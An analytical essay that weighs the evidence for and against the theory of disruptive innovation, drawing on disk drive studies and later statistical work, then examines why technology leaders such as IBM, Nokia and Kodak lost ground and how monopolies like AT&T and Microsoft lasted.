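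In the version that Christensen and Michael Raynor published in 2003, the theory of disruptive innovation is a chain of four claims:

1. Established firms improve their products every year in ways that their most demanding customers value. Christensen called this sustaining innovation.
2. The products improve faster than customers' needs grow, so they become better than many customers require. This is overshoot.
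3. A newcomer offers something simpler, cheaper or more convenient that performs worse on the usual measures. Established firms are able to make it too, but the sales and profits look too small to bother with.
4. The newcomer's product improves until it satisfies the main market, and the established firms lose that market.

An invented example shows why overshoot matters. Suppose ordinary customers need a performance score of 100, and their needs grow by 5 percent a year. The leader's product scores 120, the newcomer's scores 50, and both improve by 20 percent a year. The newcomer's product will be good enough for these customers in a little over five years. The leader's will still be 2.4 times as good, but they won't need the extra performance and can choose on price. If their needs also grew by 20 percent a year, the newcomer's product would never be good enough.

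The third claim was the most original. Earlier scholars had argued that dominant firms lose their lead when their skills become obsolete, but Christensen thought they often lose it despite having the right skills.

Stratechery's *Critiquing Disruption Theory* argues that Christensen had two theories. In the original theory, a new product attracts customers whom the established firms never served. In the other, it takes those firms' least profitable customers. Christensen and Raynor expected established firms to ignore a newcomer in a new market, and to retreat when a newcomer entered the low end of their existing market.

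### The disk drive industry

Christensen developed the theory by studying makers of hard disk drives, which store a computer's data on spinning disks. A friend had told him that geneticists study fruit flies because a generation lasts only a day, and that disk drives were the closest equivalent in business. The industry named each generation of drives after the diameter of the disk. Mainframes used 14-inch drives, minicomputers 8-inch drives, desktop computers 5.25-inch and later 3.5-inch drives, and notebook computers eventually 2.5-inch drives.

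Each smaller drive looked like a poor product to the customers of the previous generation. Christensen compared two of them as they stood in 1981:

| | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 megabytes | 10 megabytes |
| Time to find data | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Price of the drive | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |

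Minicomputer makers had no reason to buy the smaller 5.25-inch drive, which was slower and cost four times as much per megabyte. Desktop computer makers cared more about its low weight and lower total price. Engineers then learned to pack more data onto each disk, and within a few years the 5.25-inch drive was good enough for minicomputers too.

In Christensen's account, two-thirds of the 14-inch manufacturers never introduced an 8-inch drive, and the rest were about two years late. All the independent 14-inch manufacturers eventually left the industry. He excluded computer companies such as IBM, which made drives for their own machines and survived.

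Seagate, the leading maker of 5.25-inch drives, was his best-known example. Its engineers had working 3.5-inch prototypes by 1985. Its main customers, desktop computer makers, showed little interest, and managers shelved the project. Conner Peripherals, a new firm, sold 3.5-inch drives for portable computers. Seagate did not ship its own until 1988.

### Familiar parts in a new arrangement

Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark had offered a different explanation in 1990. An architectural innovation keeps most of a product's components but changes how they fit together. Established firms organise their engineering teams around the old design, and their engineers stop asking questions that the old design has settled. The firms can therefore misjudge an architectural innovation even when they understand every component.

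Henderson and Clark studied photolithographic aligners, the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Older aligners pressed a mask against the wafer, and a later type held the mask slightly away from it. Kasper Instruments led the market for the older type, which had a mechanism for separating the mask from the wafer while the operator lined them up. When Canon brought out a better machine of the new type, Kasper's engineers examined it and dismissed it as a copy of their own. They had not seen how much more accurately the gap had to be set when the mask stayed off the wafer during printing.

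According to *The Other Disruption* (2017), aligners went through four such waves of change while prices stayed stable. The newcomers sold better machines to the established firms' existing customers, rather than starting with a cheap product for neglected customers, as Christensen's theory would suggest.

Christensen's theory implies that a struggling firm needs a team that is free to pursue small new markets, while Henderson and Clark's implies that it needs to reorganise its engineers. Shrinking a disk drive also rearranged familiar parts, so either theory could explain why the established drive makers struggled. Christensen's best evidence for his was the move from 3.5-inch to 2.5-inch drives. The design changed again, but the notebook makers who bought the larger drives also wanted the smaller ones, and the established firms kept their lead.

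### Cases chosen after the outcome

The historian Jill Lepore attacked the theory in a 2014 *New Yorker* article, *The Disruption Machine*, and much of her criticism concerned Christensen's choice of cases. Electronic Design's *Lepore challenges 'The Innovator's Dilemma,' Christensen responds* quotes her figures for Seagate, whose sales doubled between 1989 and 1990 to $2.4 billion. In 1997, when Christensen's book came out, Seagate was the largest company in the industry, and most of the newcomers he had praised no longer existed.

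This is a fair objection to calling Seagate a failure, but the sales growth doesn't show that it responded well to the 3.5-inch drive, because much of that growth came from buying Control Data's disk drive business in 1989. A disk drive specialist later told other researchers that Seagate did overlook the smaller drive and lost its leadership for a time, so whether it counts as a victim of disruption depends on the year examined.

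Slate's *Clayton Christensen and Disruptive Innovation* (2014) summarises Lepore's other objections. Lepore thought U.S. Steel had been hurt more by labour problems than by the small mills that Christensen blamed. Lepore also noted the failure of the Disruptive Growth Fund, which Christensen started in 2000 to invest according to the theory and which closed within a year. However, a single fund launched just before a stock market crash is weak evidence for or against the theory.

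A more serious charge, in a passage reprinted in Longreads' *Which Kind of Failure Are You* (2014), was that the reasoning of the theory's advocates is circular. They conclude that an established company that fails didn't disrupt itself, and that one that succeeds hasn't failed yet.

Christensen called Lepore's article "a criminal act of dishonesty", according to Business Insider's *Clayton Christensen*. The journalist Will Oremus, quoted in EdSurge's *Disputing the Theory Behind Disruptive Innovation* (2014), argued that Lepore's counterexamples were also cherry-picked, so they could not disprove the theory any more than Christensen's examples could prove it.

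Choosing cases by their outcome can make a rare event look like the rule. Suppose newcomers launch 100 cheap, inferior products, and ten eventually take over the main market. A researcher who studies only those ten will find that the cheap product won every time, although the other 90 did not. Predictions are a better test, and several of Christensen's were wrong. In 1995, he and Joseph Bower warned that drive makers were neglecting the new 1.8-inch format. Those drives sold for some years in portable music players but never displaced the 2.5-inch drive, and manufacturers later dropped them. In 2003, Christensen and Raynor expected ultrasound to displace X-rays and other radiation imaging, but the older technology improved faster. Critics selected these examples, so the examples can't establish how often the predictions failed.

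### What experts thought of 77 cases

Christensen replied to statistical critics that their measures were too blunt and that detailed case histories supported his theory. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh examined those case histories in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They listed all 77 examples of disruption in Christensen's first book and its 2003 sequel, and consulted at least one expert on each. They did not mention disruption until the end of each conversation. If experts on the same case disagreed, the researchers recorded the answer that favoured the theory.

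| Claim | Cases that fit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Established firms were improving their products | 53 | 69% |
| The improvement overshot customers' needs | 17 | 22% |
| Established firms could have responded | 47 | 61% |
| Established firms floundered | 48 | 62% |
| All four | 7 | 9% |

Amazon, Salesforce and the accounting program QuickBooks were among the cases that fitted the theory well, but meatpacking did not. Christensen and Raynor thought that large plants with refrigerated railcars had disrupted local butchers, but butchers had worked with the same tools for decades and were not improving. In legal education, accreditation rules limited how many online courses the established law schools could offer. The postal services that supposedly should have offered email lacked the skills to do so, and their executives had little control over prices or labour practices.

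The overshoot condition was the main reason the total was only seven. A health care expert, asked whether surgery had exceeded patients' needs before less invasive methods arrived, replied, "What would such overshoot look like: too little risk of death?" However, the survey's question was stricter than the theory requires. It asked whether products were improving faster than *most* customers could absorb, but a newcomer needs only some overserved customers to get started.

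The economist Joshua Gans went further in Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* and called overshoot a side issue, since a firm can serve its current customers perfectly and still miss a new technology. Gans also argued that the theory applies only to well-run firms that are improving their products, so a fair test would count how many firms floundered among only the 53 cases that fit that description. The totals in the table only narrow that number to between 24 and 48. Gans also wanted a stricter definition of failure, which would lower the number.

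Baatartogtokh replied that overshoot explains why a newcomer finds neglected customers, and that Christensen and Raynor had chosen the cases themselves, which should have favoured their theory. The second point is strong, because a theory that fits 9 percent of its own examples, or even a third of them under a looser test, is unlikely to do better on a random sample.

*Debating Disruptive Innovation*, by Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman, raises a better objection to the method. The survey had only 79 experts for 77 cases, so most verdicts probably rest on one expert's opinion.

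King and Baatartogtokh also found simpler explanations for many of the cases. In at least 40 percent, economies of scale had grown, so the market had room for fewer firms. In at least 30 percent, newcomers far outnumbered established firms. If five established chains and 95 new ones each try a different kind of roadside restaurant, and every idea has the same chance of being the best, a newcomer will win 95 percent of the time, even if the established chains make no mistakes.

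### Do established firms stay out of new markets?

King and Tucci, in *Incumbent Entry into New Market Niches*, avoided the problem of selected cases by studying nearly every firm that made hard disk drives between 1976 and 1995, 174 in total. They asked which established firms went on to make the next size of drive. If serving existing customers makes managers overlook new ones, the firms with the most sales experience should have been the least likely to do so.

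Experienced firms were the most likely to enter. One standard deviation more experience raised the odds of entering in a given year by about 86 percent, which would turn a 10 percent chance into about 17 percent. Experienced firms also gained more from entering. King and Tucci estimated that the typical firm that chose to make 5.25-inch drives sold about 87,000 units and would have sold 6,000 if it had stayed out. They estimated that the firms that stayed out would also have sold more by entering, 18,000 units instead of 3,000, but this comparison leaves out the cost of entry and the effect of more competitors on everyone's sales.

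Eight of the ten largest drive makers in 1995 had started with an earlier size, and five of those had started with 14-inch drives. This seems to contradict Christensen's account, in which all the independent 14-inch makers disappeared. The likely reason is that King and Tucci included companies that made drives for their own computers. These companies had a guaranteed customer, but they were no more likely than other firms to enter a new market. The two newcomers in the top ten were Samsung and Conner. The computer maker Compaq had financed Conner and for several years bought 70 percent of its output.

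The result concerns the typical established firm, whereas Christensen was mainly interested in the few leading firms. King and Tucci accepted that inertia might outweigh experience in the largest firms. They found no significant evidence that the top five were slower to enter, but with so few firms they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Established firms have also introduced many radical innovations in other industries. In 2000, Rajesh Chandy and Gerard Tellis traced the origins of radical innovations in consumer durables and office products. They found that small firms and outsiders introduced most of the older ones, but large, established firms introduced most of those after the Second World War. Introducing an innovation may not be enough to keep a lead, though, because the firm may still fail to profit from it.

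Ashish Sood and Tellis (2011) tested Christensen's theory more directly on 36 technologies in seven markets. Technologies that started out worse on the main measure of performance came from established firms as often as from newcomers. They were not cheaper than the older technologies, and they rarely disrupted firms. New and old technologies often overtook each other more than once, so a technology that overtook another early on did not necessarily win.

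### Why the disk drive makers were late

Established drive makers moved more slowly than newcomers. Igami's 2013 draft of *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* pooled four changes of drive size and found that only about half of the established firms ever adopted the new size, and those that did adopted it about two years after the newcomers on average. Part of this contrast results from the definitions, because a newcomer appears in the records only if it made the new drive.

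To find the cause, Igami focused on the shift from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998, and added firms that had announced a drive but never shipped one. Three forces could have affected when established firms adopted the new technology. The replacement effect would delay them, pre-emption would hurry them, and their adoption costs could be higher or lower than a newcomer's.

Igami estimated these forces in three steps:

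1. Prices and sales revealed how readily buyers would switch between the two sizes, and therefore how many old drives a firm would lose by selling new ones.
2. These estimates gave the profit each kind of firm would earn with any number of competitors.
3. Igami then searched for the adoption costs that would make the firms' actual decisions to enter, wait or leave look most sensible, given those profits.

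Adoption cost established firms 1.99 in the model's units, compared with 4.60 for newcomers. Most of the newcomers' cost came from entering the industry, so they may still have been better at developing the drive itself.

Igami then reran the model, switching off one force at a time. In the draft, established firms trailed newcomers by an average of 10.3 percentage points in the share that had adopted. When established firms ignored the loss of old sales (the replacement effect), the gap fell to 5.3 points. The other two forces had helped established firms, so switching off either one widened the gap, to 16.5 points in one case and 51.7 in the other. The published version, *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami 2017), concludes that the replacement effect explains at least 57 percent of the gap. The three forces work in opposing directions and influence each other, so their effects do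 not add up to 100 percent.

Pre-emption mattered only while the market had room for more producers. In the model, an established firm's yearly chance of adopting the 3.5-inch drive peaked at 37 percent in 1988 and then fell to 1 percent. By then a dozen firms were already making the drive, and becoming the thirteenth was no longer profitable.

On this evidence, much of what looked like complacency was incumbents' reasonable reluctance to compete with their own products. But the model assumes that managers correctly foresaw demand, so it could not have detected the short-sightedness that Christensen described. Any such bias would have appeared in the estimates as a higher cost of adoption. Igami also studied the change in drive size where old and new drives competed most directly, because both were used in the same desktop computers. The replacement effect was probably weaker when 8-inch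 drives first appeared, because minicomputer makers were not buying 14-inch drives.

### Which parts of the theory hold up

Good evidence from disk drives supports the claim that established firms respond late to some new products. Christensen's explanation for the delay is less certain, because the replacement effect accounts for much of it without any failure of judgement. Managers still misjudge threats sometimes. The big meatpackers dismissed boxed beef because their own attempts at frozen beef had failed, and software managers overlooked Salesforce. But better judgement would not have saved every firm, because a change from analogue to digital technology, like the one that ruined Kodak, can require different engineers and factories.

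The claim that established firms then fall "nearly every time" is wrong even for Christensen's own examples. King and Baatartogtokh recommend treating the theory as a warning instead of a prediction, and applying it only where products improve faster than customers can use the improvements. By that standard, a leader has less to fear from a rival's cheaper, inferior product if its own customers still want every improvement it can deliver.

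A newcomer also cannot count on being ignored. Christensen co-wrote a teaching case about a startup whose managers hoped that the limited appeal of its very thin camera would keep large companies away. An established competitor noticed the camera, brought out a better one and drove the startup from the market. In *Disruptive Timing*, a later economic model, a newcomer can choose when to enter in order to delay or prevent the incumbent's response.

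## Technology leaders that lost their position when the platform changed

A platform shift usually changes more than a new generation of one component, such as the next size of disk drive, because customers, software firms and sometimes factories move to a different technology together. The table compares seven companies that lost ground in such a shift. It includes Microsoft, which never led in phones, because Microsoft led in PC software.

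| Company | High point | What changed | What the company did | How long the fall took | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, in PCs | $4 billion of sales in 1984 | Rivals copied its open design | Tried to replace it with a closed one | About 7 years | Compaq, Intel, Microsoft |
| Digital Equipment | Second-largest computer maker, late 1980s | Workstations and PCs | Launched three incompatible PCs in 1982 | About 10 years | Sun, Compaq |
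| Kodak | About 90% of US film sales, mid-1970s | Digital photography | Invested in it for decades | 11 years after film sales began to fall | Canon, Sony, then phone makers |
| Nokia | 39% of all phones, early 2008 | Touchscreen phones with app stores | Developed several operating systems, then adopted Microsoft's | About 5 years | Apple, Samsung, Google |
| BlackBerry | About 20% of smartphones, 2009 | The same | Released a touchscreen phone in 2008 and a new operating system in 2013 | About 7 years | Apple, Samsung, Google |
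| Microsoft, in phones | About 12% of smartphones, 2008 | The same, and Google's free Android software | Rewrote its system, then bought Nokia's phone business | About 8 years | Google, Apple |
| Intel | Over 95% of server processors, 2017 | Phones, outsourced manufacturing, AI | Tried to enter each new market | Revenue fell by a third from 2021 to 2025 | TSMC, Arm, AMD, Nvidia |

People write about these companies because they fell, so the cases don't show how often leaders lose their position when the platform changes. IBM had come through an earlier platform change very well. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) recounts that in 1964 IBM introduced System/360, a single family of compatible computers, against the wishes of every manager of an existing computer line. System/360 brought in more revenue than any other computer product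 line for over two decades.

The cases are more useful for testing explanations of why leaders fall. If leaders usually fall because they don't see the threat, most of these companies should have been slow to notice it.

### Entering from a neighbouring market

Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999), in *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*, studied thirty years of competition between computer platforms, which are sets of compatible hardware and software. Challengers rarely beat an established platform by competing with it directly. A company that left IBM's mainframes would have had to replace its programs and retrain its staff, and no newcomer could offer enough to make that worthwhile.

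Successful challengers first sold to different customers, who cared little about compatibility with the leader's products. Those sales paid for improvements and attracted outside programmers. By the time the new platform could do what the leader's customers needed, it already had its own software and users. Bresnahan and Greenstein call this indirect entry. Unlike Christensen's disruption, it doesn't require the challenger's product to be inferior or the leader's product to exceed what its customers need.

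In the example of the architects who shared a design program, a seller who entered their market directly had to give the first architect to switch a discount of $790. Suppose instead that 80 interior designers already use the new program, and that an architect gains as much from exchanging drawings with them as with other architects. The first architect to switch would then come out $10 ahead with no discount, and the others would follow.

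Digital Equipment (DEC) entered IBM's market by selling minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than mainframes, mainly to engineers. Many people at IBM correctly predicted that DEC would move on to IBM's corporate customers. IBM responded with the 4300, a compromise between its divisions that was only partly compatible with its mainframes and cost more than DEC's machines. Most customers rejected it.

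DEC then lost its own market to workstations (powerful desktop computers for engineers) and PCs, which had also emerged at other companies. DEC had noticed PCs early enough to launch three models in 1982, but they were incompatible with one another. The company lost $2.8 billion in its 1992 financial year. Compaq, a PC maker founded in 1982, bought DEC in 1998.

Intel has faced several competitors that started in other markets. The British company Arm licenses processor designs that use little power, which made them popular in phones long before they were a serious choice for PCs or servers. Apple began replacing Intel's processors in its Mac computers with its own Arm-based designs in 2020, and cloud companies have put Arm-based processors in their servers. Making phone chips also helped TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for other firms, pay for better factories. TSMC's revenue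 passed Intel's in 2022. Nvidia made graphics processors for video games before researchers used them for AI.

Intel made Arm-based phone processors until it sold that business in 2006. Around the same time, it declined to supply the iPhone's processor because it expected the price to be below its costs. Intel later spent heavily to correct this misjudgement, and its mobile division lost over $4 billion in 2014 alone.

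AMD's success against Intel is an exception to the rule that head-on attacks usually fail. Its share of the market for servers with Intel-type processors rose from under 1 percent in 2017 to over a quarter in 2025. AMD's processors ran the same software as Intel's, so customers gave up little by switching. Intel had also fallen years behind schedule with a new manufacturing process, while AMD could use TSMC's process.

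### IBM's personal computer

IBM at first ignored PCs, which were mostly for hobbyists until office workers began buying them in the late 1970s to run spreadsheets. An IBM group in Boca Raton, Florida, had already studied every PC on the market, and IBM's top management committee gave the group less than a year to produce one.

IBM's PC group worked almost as a separate company. It bought most of its parts from outsiders, including Intel's processor and Microsoft's operating system, and sold through shops such as Sears. It also published technical details so that other firms could make compatible software and equipment. Any senior manager who objected to its plans had to travel to headquarters at once to explain why, and for a year nobody objected. By 1984 the PC business had over $4 billion in revenue, enough to make it the world's third-largest computer company if it had been independent.

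The PC business's mistakes then began to worry the rest of IBM. A home computer, the PCjr, sold badly, and a later model had faulty hard drives. Failures like these were normal for PC companies, which released products quickly and took risks. But IBM's mainframe customers paid for reliability, and the mainframe division feared the failures would hurt the company's reputation. The sales force also complained that it earned no commission when its customers bought PCs from a shop.

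IBM ended the PC division's independence in early 1985. New models then had to satisfy other divisions, and they came out late and at high prices. Compaq sold the first PC with Intel's 386 processor, ahead of IBM. IBM then introduced the PS/2, whose proprietary design was meant to help PCs use data stored on mainframes, a feature few buyers wanted yet. In 1988 a group of competitors agreed on a rival standard that worked with older equipment. By the early 1990s Microsoft's Windows set the standard for PCs, and IBM was one of many manufacturers.

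### When one reputation has to serve two businesses

Bresnahan and colleagues attribute IBM's retreat to diseconomies of scope, which exist when two businesses do worse inside one firm than they would separately. IBM could give the PC division its own suppliers and shops, but customers judged both businesses by the same reputation, which they call a necessarily shared asset. IBM could have sold PCs under another name, but its own name was a large part of why companies bought them.

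An invented example shows why a sensible firm might hold its new business back:

| Yearly profit | Known for caution | Known for speed |
|---|---|---|
| Old business | $10 billion | $8 billion |
| New business | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Both in one firm | $11 billion | $10 billion |

Two separate firms could earn $12 billion, because each could have the reputation that suited its business. A single firm earns the most by choosing caution, even though this halves the profit of the new business. It would earn more by choosing speed only once speed would add more than $2 billion a year to the new business, and by then an independent rival may be far ahead.

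This differs from the replacement effect, because in the example the new product takes no sales from the old one. PCs were not yet a substitute for mainframes in the early 1980s either, so Bresnahan and colleagues reject lost mainframe sales as the explanation for IBM's failure. They also reject poor management as the explanation, because IBM understood the new market well enough to create the PC market's leading product.

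Bresnahan and colleagues give strong evidence of the conflict inside IBM, but they also argue that ending the PC division's independence made IBM's loss of technical leadership inevitable. That claim is harder to accept, because IBM's open design let competitors buy nearly the same parts, and an independent IBM PC company would have faced those competitors too. Compaq had no mainframe business to protect, and it never controlled the PC standard either. Bresnahan and colleagues themselves say it would be extremely difficult to work out what would have happened if IBM had chosen differently.

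### Microsoft on the internet and in phones

Microsoft, which had gained the most from IBM's retreat, had a similar problem in the 1990s. Netscape's web browser used open standards, and Microsoft's managers saw that it could weaken Windows. They set up a separate engineering group to build a Microsoft browser, and the group grew to more than 4,000 people.

The new group at Microsoft wanted to support open standards, while the managers of Windows wanted the browser to protect Windows. According to Bresnahan and colleagues, Microsoft eventually gave the Windows business control. Other companies could see the conflict of interest, so it was hard for Microsoft to persuade them that it would keep the web open. Microsoft won the browser contest but gained little from search, online shopping or social networks. Bresnahan and colleagues think it gave up a great deal of profit, but because Windows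 was so valuable, they don't claim that the choice was clearly wrong at the time.

Network effects probably explain more of Microsoft's failure in phones. Its software was on phones years before the iPhone came out in 2007. Phone makers paid a fee to use it, while Google gave Android away because it expected to earn money from searches on the phones. Microsoft released a completely new system in 2010, but by then developers were writing apps for the iPhone and Android, and customers wanted phones that had those apps. Microsoft's share of smartphone sales never recovered to much more than 3 percent. It agreed to buy Nokia's phone business in 2013 and wrote off more than the purchase price two years later.

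### Nokia and BlackBerry

Nokia's share of all mobile phones peaked at 39 percent in early 2008, according to *The curse of agility* (Lamberg, Lubinaitė and colleagues, 2019). *The Lessons of Nokia* (Huy and Vuori) gives its share of the global market in 2007 as half, which is close to its share of smartphones alone. Nokia agreed to sell its whole phone business just over five years after the peak.

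Nokia released a touchscreen phone in 2004, and its engineers knew about the iPhone around a year before its launch. Nokia's main difficulty was software. Its operating system, Symbian, needed little memory or power, which was a great advantage on early smartphones. But Nokia adapted Symbian separately for many models, and an app that worked on one phone might not work on another. Lamberg and colleagues also found that top managers chose cheaper processors because inexpensive phones brought in most of the revenue. Nokia then tried to match its rivals' features on slower hardware.

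Nokia was developing operating systems besides Symbian. In 2010 it gave up one of them, Maemo, to work with Intel on another, MeeGo. By early 2011 Symbian was out of date and its replacement was not ready, so Nokia adopted Microsoft's system.

Nokia's growing sales made its decline less obvious. In the quarterly results that BGR published, Nokia sold 28.3 million smartphones and mobile computers in the last quarter of 2010, 36 percent more than a year earlier. But its share of that market fell from about 40 to 31 percent, which implies that the market grew by about 75 percent. Nokia had already reported a 43 percent fall in its phone division's operating profit for 2009, which was an earlier sign of trouble, though the recession was an obvious alternative explanation.

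BlackBerry's sales looked even healthier. Companies liked its phones for their keyboards and secure email, and its revenue reached a record $19.9 billion in the year to February 2011, four years after Apple announced the iPhone. By the year to February 2015, revenue had fallen to $3.3 billion, and in 2016 the company stopped making its own phones. Anyone who judged either firm's security by its sales would have noticed the danger very late.

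Lamberg and colleagues found that at least ten publications had offered explanations for Nokia's fall by the end of 2018. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, a study based on interviews and other qualitative evidence, attributes the fall to fear. Top managers were afraid of competitors and shareholders, while middle managers were mainly afraid of other groups inside the company. Lamberg and colleagues object to this kind of reasoning because a company with frightened managers can fail for other reasons. They instead attribute the fall to a combination of decisions, chiefly staying with the Symbian operating system too long and switching between possible successors too quickly. But they had no access to Nokia's archives either, and their account also works backwards from a known failure.

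Like Nokia, Samsung developed phones for many operating systems, including one of its own, so having too many software projects can't be enough to ruin a phone maker. Samsung turned down an offer to buy Android before Google bought it, but joined Google's Android alliance in 2007 and later overtook Nokia as the largest phone maker. Its early misjudgement did little lasting harm because it could still adopt the winning platform. Nokia could have adopted Android too, but it had more invested in its own software and did not want to become one Android maker among many.

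### Kodak and the value of winning

Kodak, the most familiar example of a company that supposedly failed to see the future, built the first digital camera in 1975. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (2023) describes half a century of work on digital technology and notes that the company's annual reports discussed dozens of digital products from the 1980s onwards. This record supports Shih (2016), a former Kodak executive, who calls the usual account a mischaracterisation in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline*.

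Kodak was for a time the largest maker of digital cameras in North America, with 28 percent of the market (King 2017, *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*). Its difficulty was that its most valuable skills were in chemistry. To make colour film, it had to coat a moving plastic sheet with up to 24 layers of chemicals at precise thicknesses, in the dark. Shih, in MIT Sloan Management Review, names only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert as competitors that could do this well enough to challenge Kodak seriously. Digital cameras used semiconductors, which many electronics companies understood better than Kodak.

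Kodak also earned less after selling a digital camera than after selling a film camera, because the owner didn't need to keep buying film. Even leading the digital camera market would not have protected Kodak for long, because phones soon took over most photography. Worldwide shipments of digital cameras fell from about 121 million in 2010 to under 9 million in 2020. Kodak went bankrupt in 2012.

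King argues that Kodak should have used its chemical skills elsewhere, as Fujifilm did when it began making coatings for flat screens. By 2017 digital cameras were only about 5 percent of Fujifilm's $21 billion business. King's advice is good in hindsight, but Kodak did try to diversify. It bought a pharmaceutical company and made photocopiers, though it later separated from its chemical business, Eastman Chemical. Fujifilm's success shows that a film company could survive, but Kodak's managers may have had no way to know which new business to choose. Kodak also had costly obligations from its years as a much larger company, so it could not simply shrink into a small digital business.

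### Keeping the old market

IBM kept its lead in mainframes after it lost control of the PC standard. Bresnahan and colleagues note that it remained the world's largest and most profitable computer company for a time. Its mainframes later lost much of their value, mainly because of competition from smaller business computers. IBM still led the mainframe market, so a study of displacement among mainframe makers would have recorded no change. Microsoft kept its Windows business after failing in phones, and Intel still sold most PC processors at the start of 2026.

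Kodak, Nokia and BlackBerry lacked this protection because customers who bought the new product had little use for the old one. A person with an iPhone rarely needed a second phone, whereas a bank that bought PCs still needed a mainframe to run its accounts. How well a leader survives a platform shift therefore depends largely on how much its customers will still need the old product.

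## Technology monopolies that lasted, and what sustained them

A few technology companies have held most of a market for decades. The five in the table include IBM and Microsoft, which kept their old markets while losing new ones. All five are famous because they lasted, so they can't show how common long monopolies are. They are more useful for distinguishing between a leader's gains from a better product and its gains from contracts or the law.

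| Monopoly | Share and period | Advantages from the product | Advantages from contracts or law | What ended or threatened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, US telephones | Nearly all, 1879–1894; about 80%, 1920s–1984 | Long-distance network | Patents, refusal to connect rivals, regulation | Microwave radio, regulators, antitrust break-up |
| IBM, mainframes | About 70% in the 1960s and 1970s, nearly all today | Customers' existing software | Control of operating system licences | Smaller computers |
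| Microsoft, PC operating systems | Over 90% of Intel-compatible PCs in the 1990s | Tens of thousands of programs | Restrictions on PC makers and internet providers | Browsers, then phones |
| Google, US search | 80% of queries in 2009, about 90% in 2020 | Quality, user data | Paid exclusive defaults | Antitrust rulings, AI chatbots |
| ASML, the most advanced chip-printing machines | 100% since about 2010 | Know-how, specialised suppliers | US research policy | Chinese attempts to build a rival machine |

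### AT&T's telephone monopoly

Alexander Graham Bell received patents on the telephone in 1876 and 1877. Western Union, a much larger telegraph company, left the telephone business in 1879 to settle a patent suit, and Bell's company then had the US market almost to itself. When the patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies entered, even though Bell's company had the largest network and a head start of more than 15 years. By 1907 the independents had about half of the country's telephones, partly because they served small towns that Bell had ignored.

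AT&T, by then the parent of the Bell companies, generally refused to connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines, so they could not easily offer calls to distant cities. Some towns had two unconnected telephone systems, and businesses often paid for both. AT&T also bought many of its competitors. In 1913, under threat of an antitrust suit, it promised to connect the independents and to stop buying direct competitors without permission.

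The promise did little to restore competition. Once independents could use AT&T's lines, they had less reason to build a rival long-distance network. In 1921 Congress exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if regulators approved them. Regulators considered telephone service a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two, and generally protected local companies from competition. The Bell companies kept about 80 percent of US telephones until 1984.

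AT&T's rules stopped customers from attaching other firms' equipment to its telephones. In the 1950s it fought and lost a long legal battle over the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep conversations private. In 1969 regulators let a small company, MCI, sell private lines between Chicago and St. Louis using microwave radio, which needed no cable between the cities. Regulators had kept long-distance prices high to make local service cheap, so AT&T's most profitable business was also the easiest to undercut. The government filed an antitrust suit in 1974, which led to the break-up of AT&T's Bell System in 1984.

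AT&T therefore stayed dominant for so long mostly because of legal protection. Its network was valuable, but its market share fell quickly during the one period when neither patents nor regulators protected it.

### IBM mainframes and the cost of rewriting programs

IBM relied much less on legal protection. Customers had written their own programs for its System/360 mainframes and would have had to rewrite many of them for another company's computer. General Electric and RCA both gave up making mainframes by 1971. RCA's machines used nearly the same instructions as System/360 but not IBM's operating system, so switching to them still took customers a lot of work.

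Gene Amdahl, one of the designers of System/360, got around this barrier. In 1975 his new company began selling mainframes that ran IBM's operating system, so customers could keep their programs. His company and Hitachi competed with IBM this way for about 25 years. They withdrew around 2000, when IBM moved to a new design that would have been expensive to match and the market had poor prospects. IBM later refused to license its operating system for computers made by a startup, Platform Solutions, and bought the startup in 2008.

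Compatibility with old software therefore protected IBM from rivals that sold incompatible machines, but not from those that copied IBM's. The government sued IBM for monopolisation in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982, on the same day it announced the AT&T settlement.

### Windows and the applications barrier

In *United States v. Microsoft*, the trial court found in 1999 that Windows had held over 90 percent of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs in every year of the previous decade. The court attributed this mainly to the applications barrier to entry, an indirect network effect in which programs attract customers, who in turn attract programmers. Windows had about 70,000 programs. IBM's OS/2 had about 2,500 at its peak and won 10 percent of the market. Apple's system had more than 12,000, which the court thought was still too few for most Windows users to consider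 switching.

This barrier was a lawful result of Windows' popularity, but Microsoft protected it illegally. Netscape's browser and the Java programming language might have let programmers write software that ran on any operating system, giving customers less reason to insist on Windows. Microsoft stopped PC makers from removing its own browser and paid or rewarded internet access providers for promoting it over Netscape's. In 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly.

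The appeals court required only that Microsoft's conduct reasonably appear capable of contributing significantly to its continued dominance. It did not require proof that Netscape or Java would have ended that dominance. Such a ruling shows that a monopolist blocked a plausible threat, but not that it would otherwise have lost its dominance.

The appeals court overturned the trial judge's order to split Microsoft in two, and it wanted a clearer causal link before imposing such a drastic remedy. A 2002 settlement made Microsoft disclose technical information to other software companies and let PC makers promote rival browsers. Most of these rules had expired by 2011. Windows still runs on most desktop and laptop computers, though many of its users now spend more time on phones.

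### Google's defaults and the 2024 judgment

Google also started with a better product. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, strongly criticizes the company but agrees that it beat AltaVista, Lycos and other early search engines by giving better results. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had since broken the law to maintain monopolies in search and in the text advertisements beside search results.

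The Justice Department's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) summarises Mehta's findings. Google's share of US searches grew from 80 percent in 2009 to nearly 90 percent in 2020, and to nearly 95 percent on mobile devices. Microsoft's Bing, in second place, had 6 percent. Google disputes this market definition because specialised sites such as Expedia also answer many of the searches that earn money.

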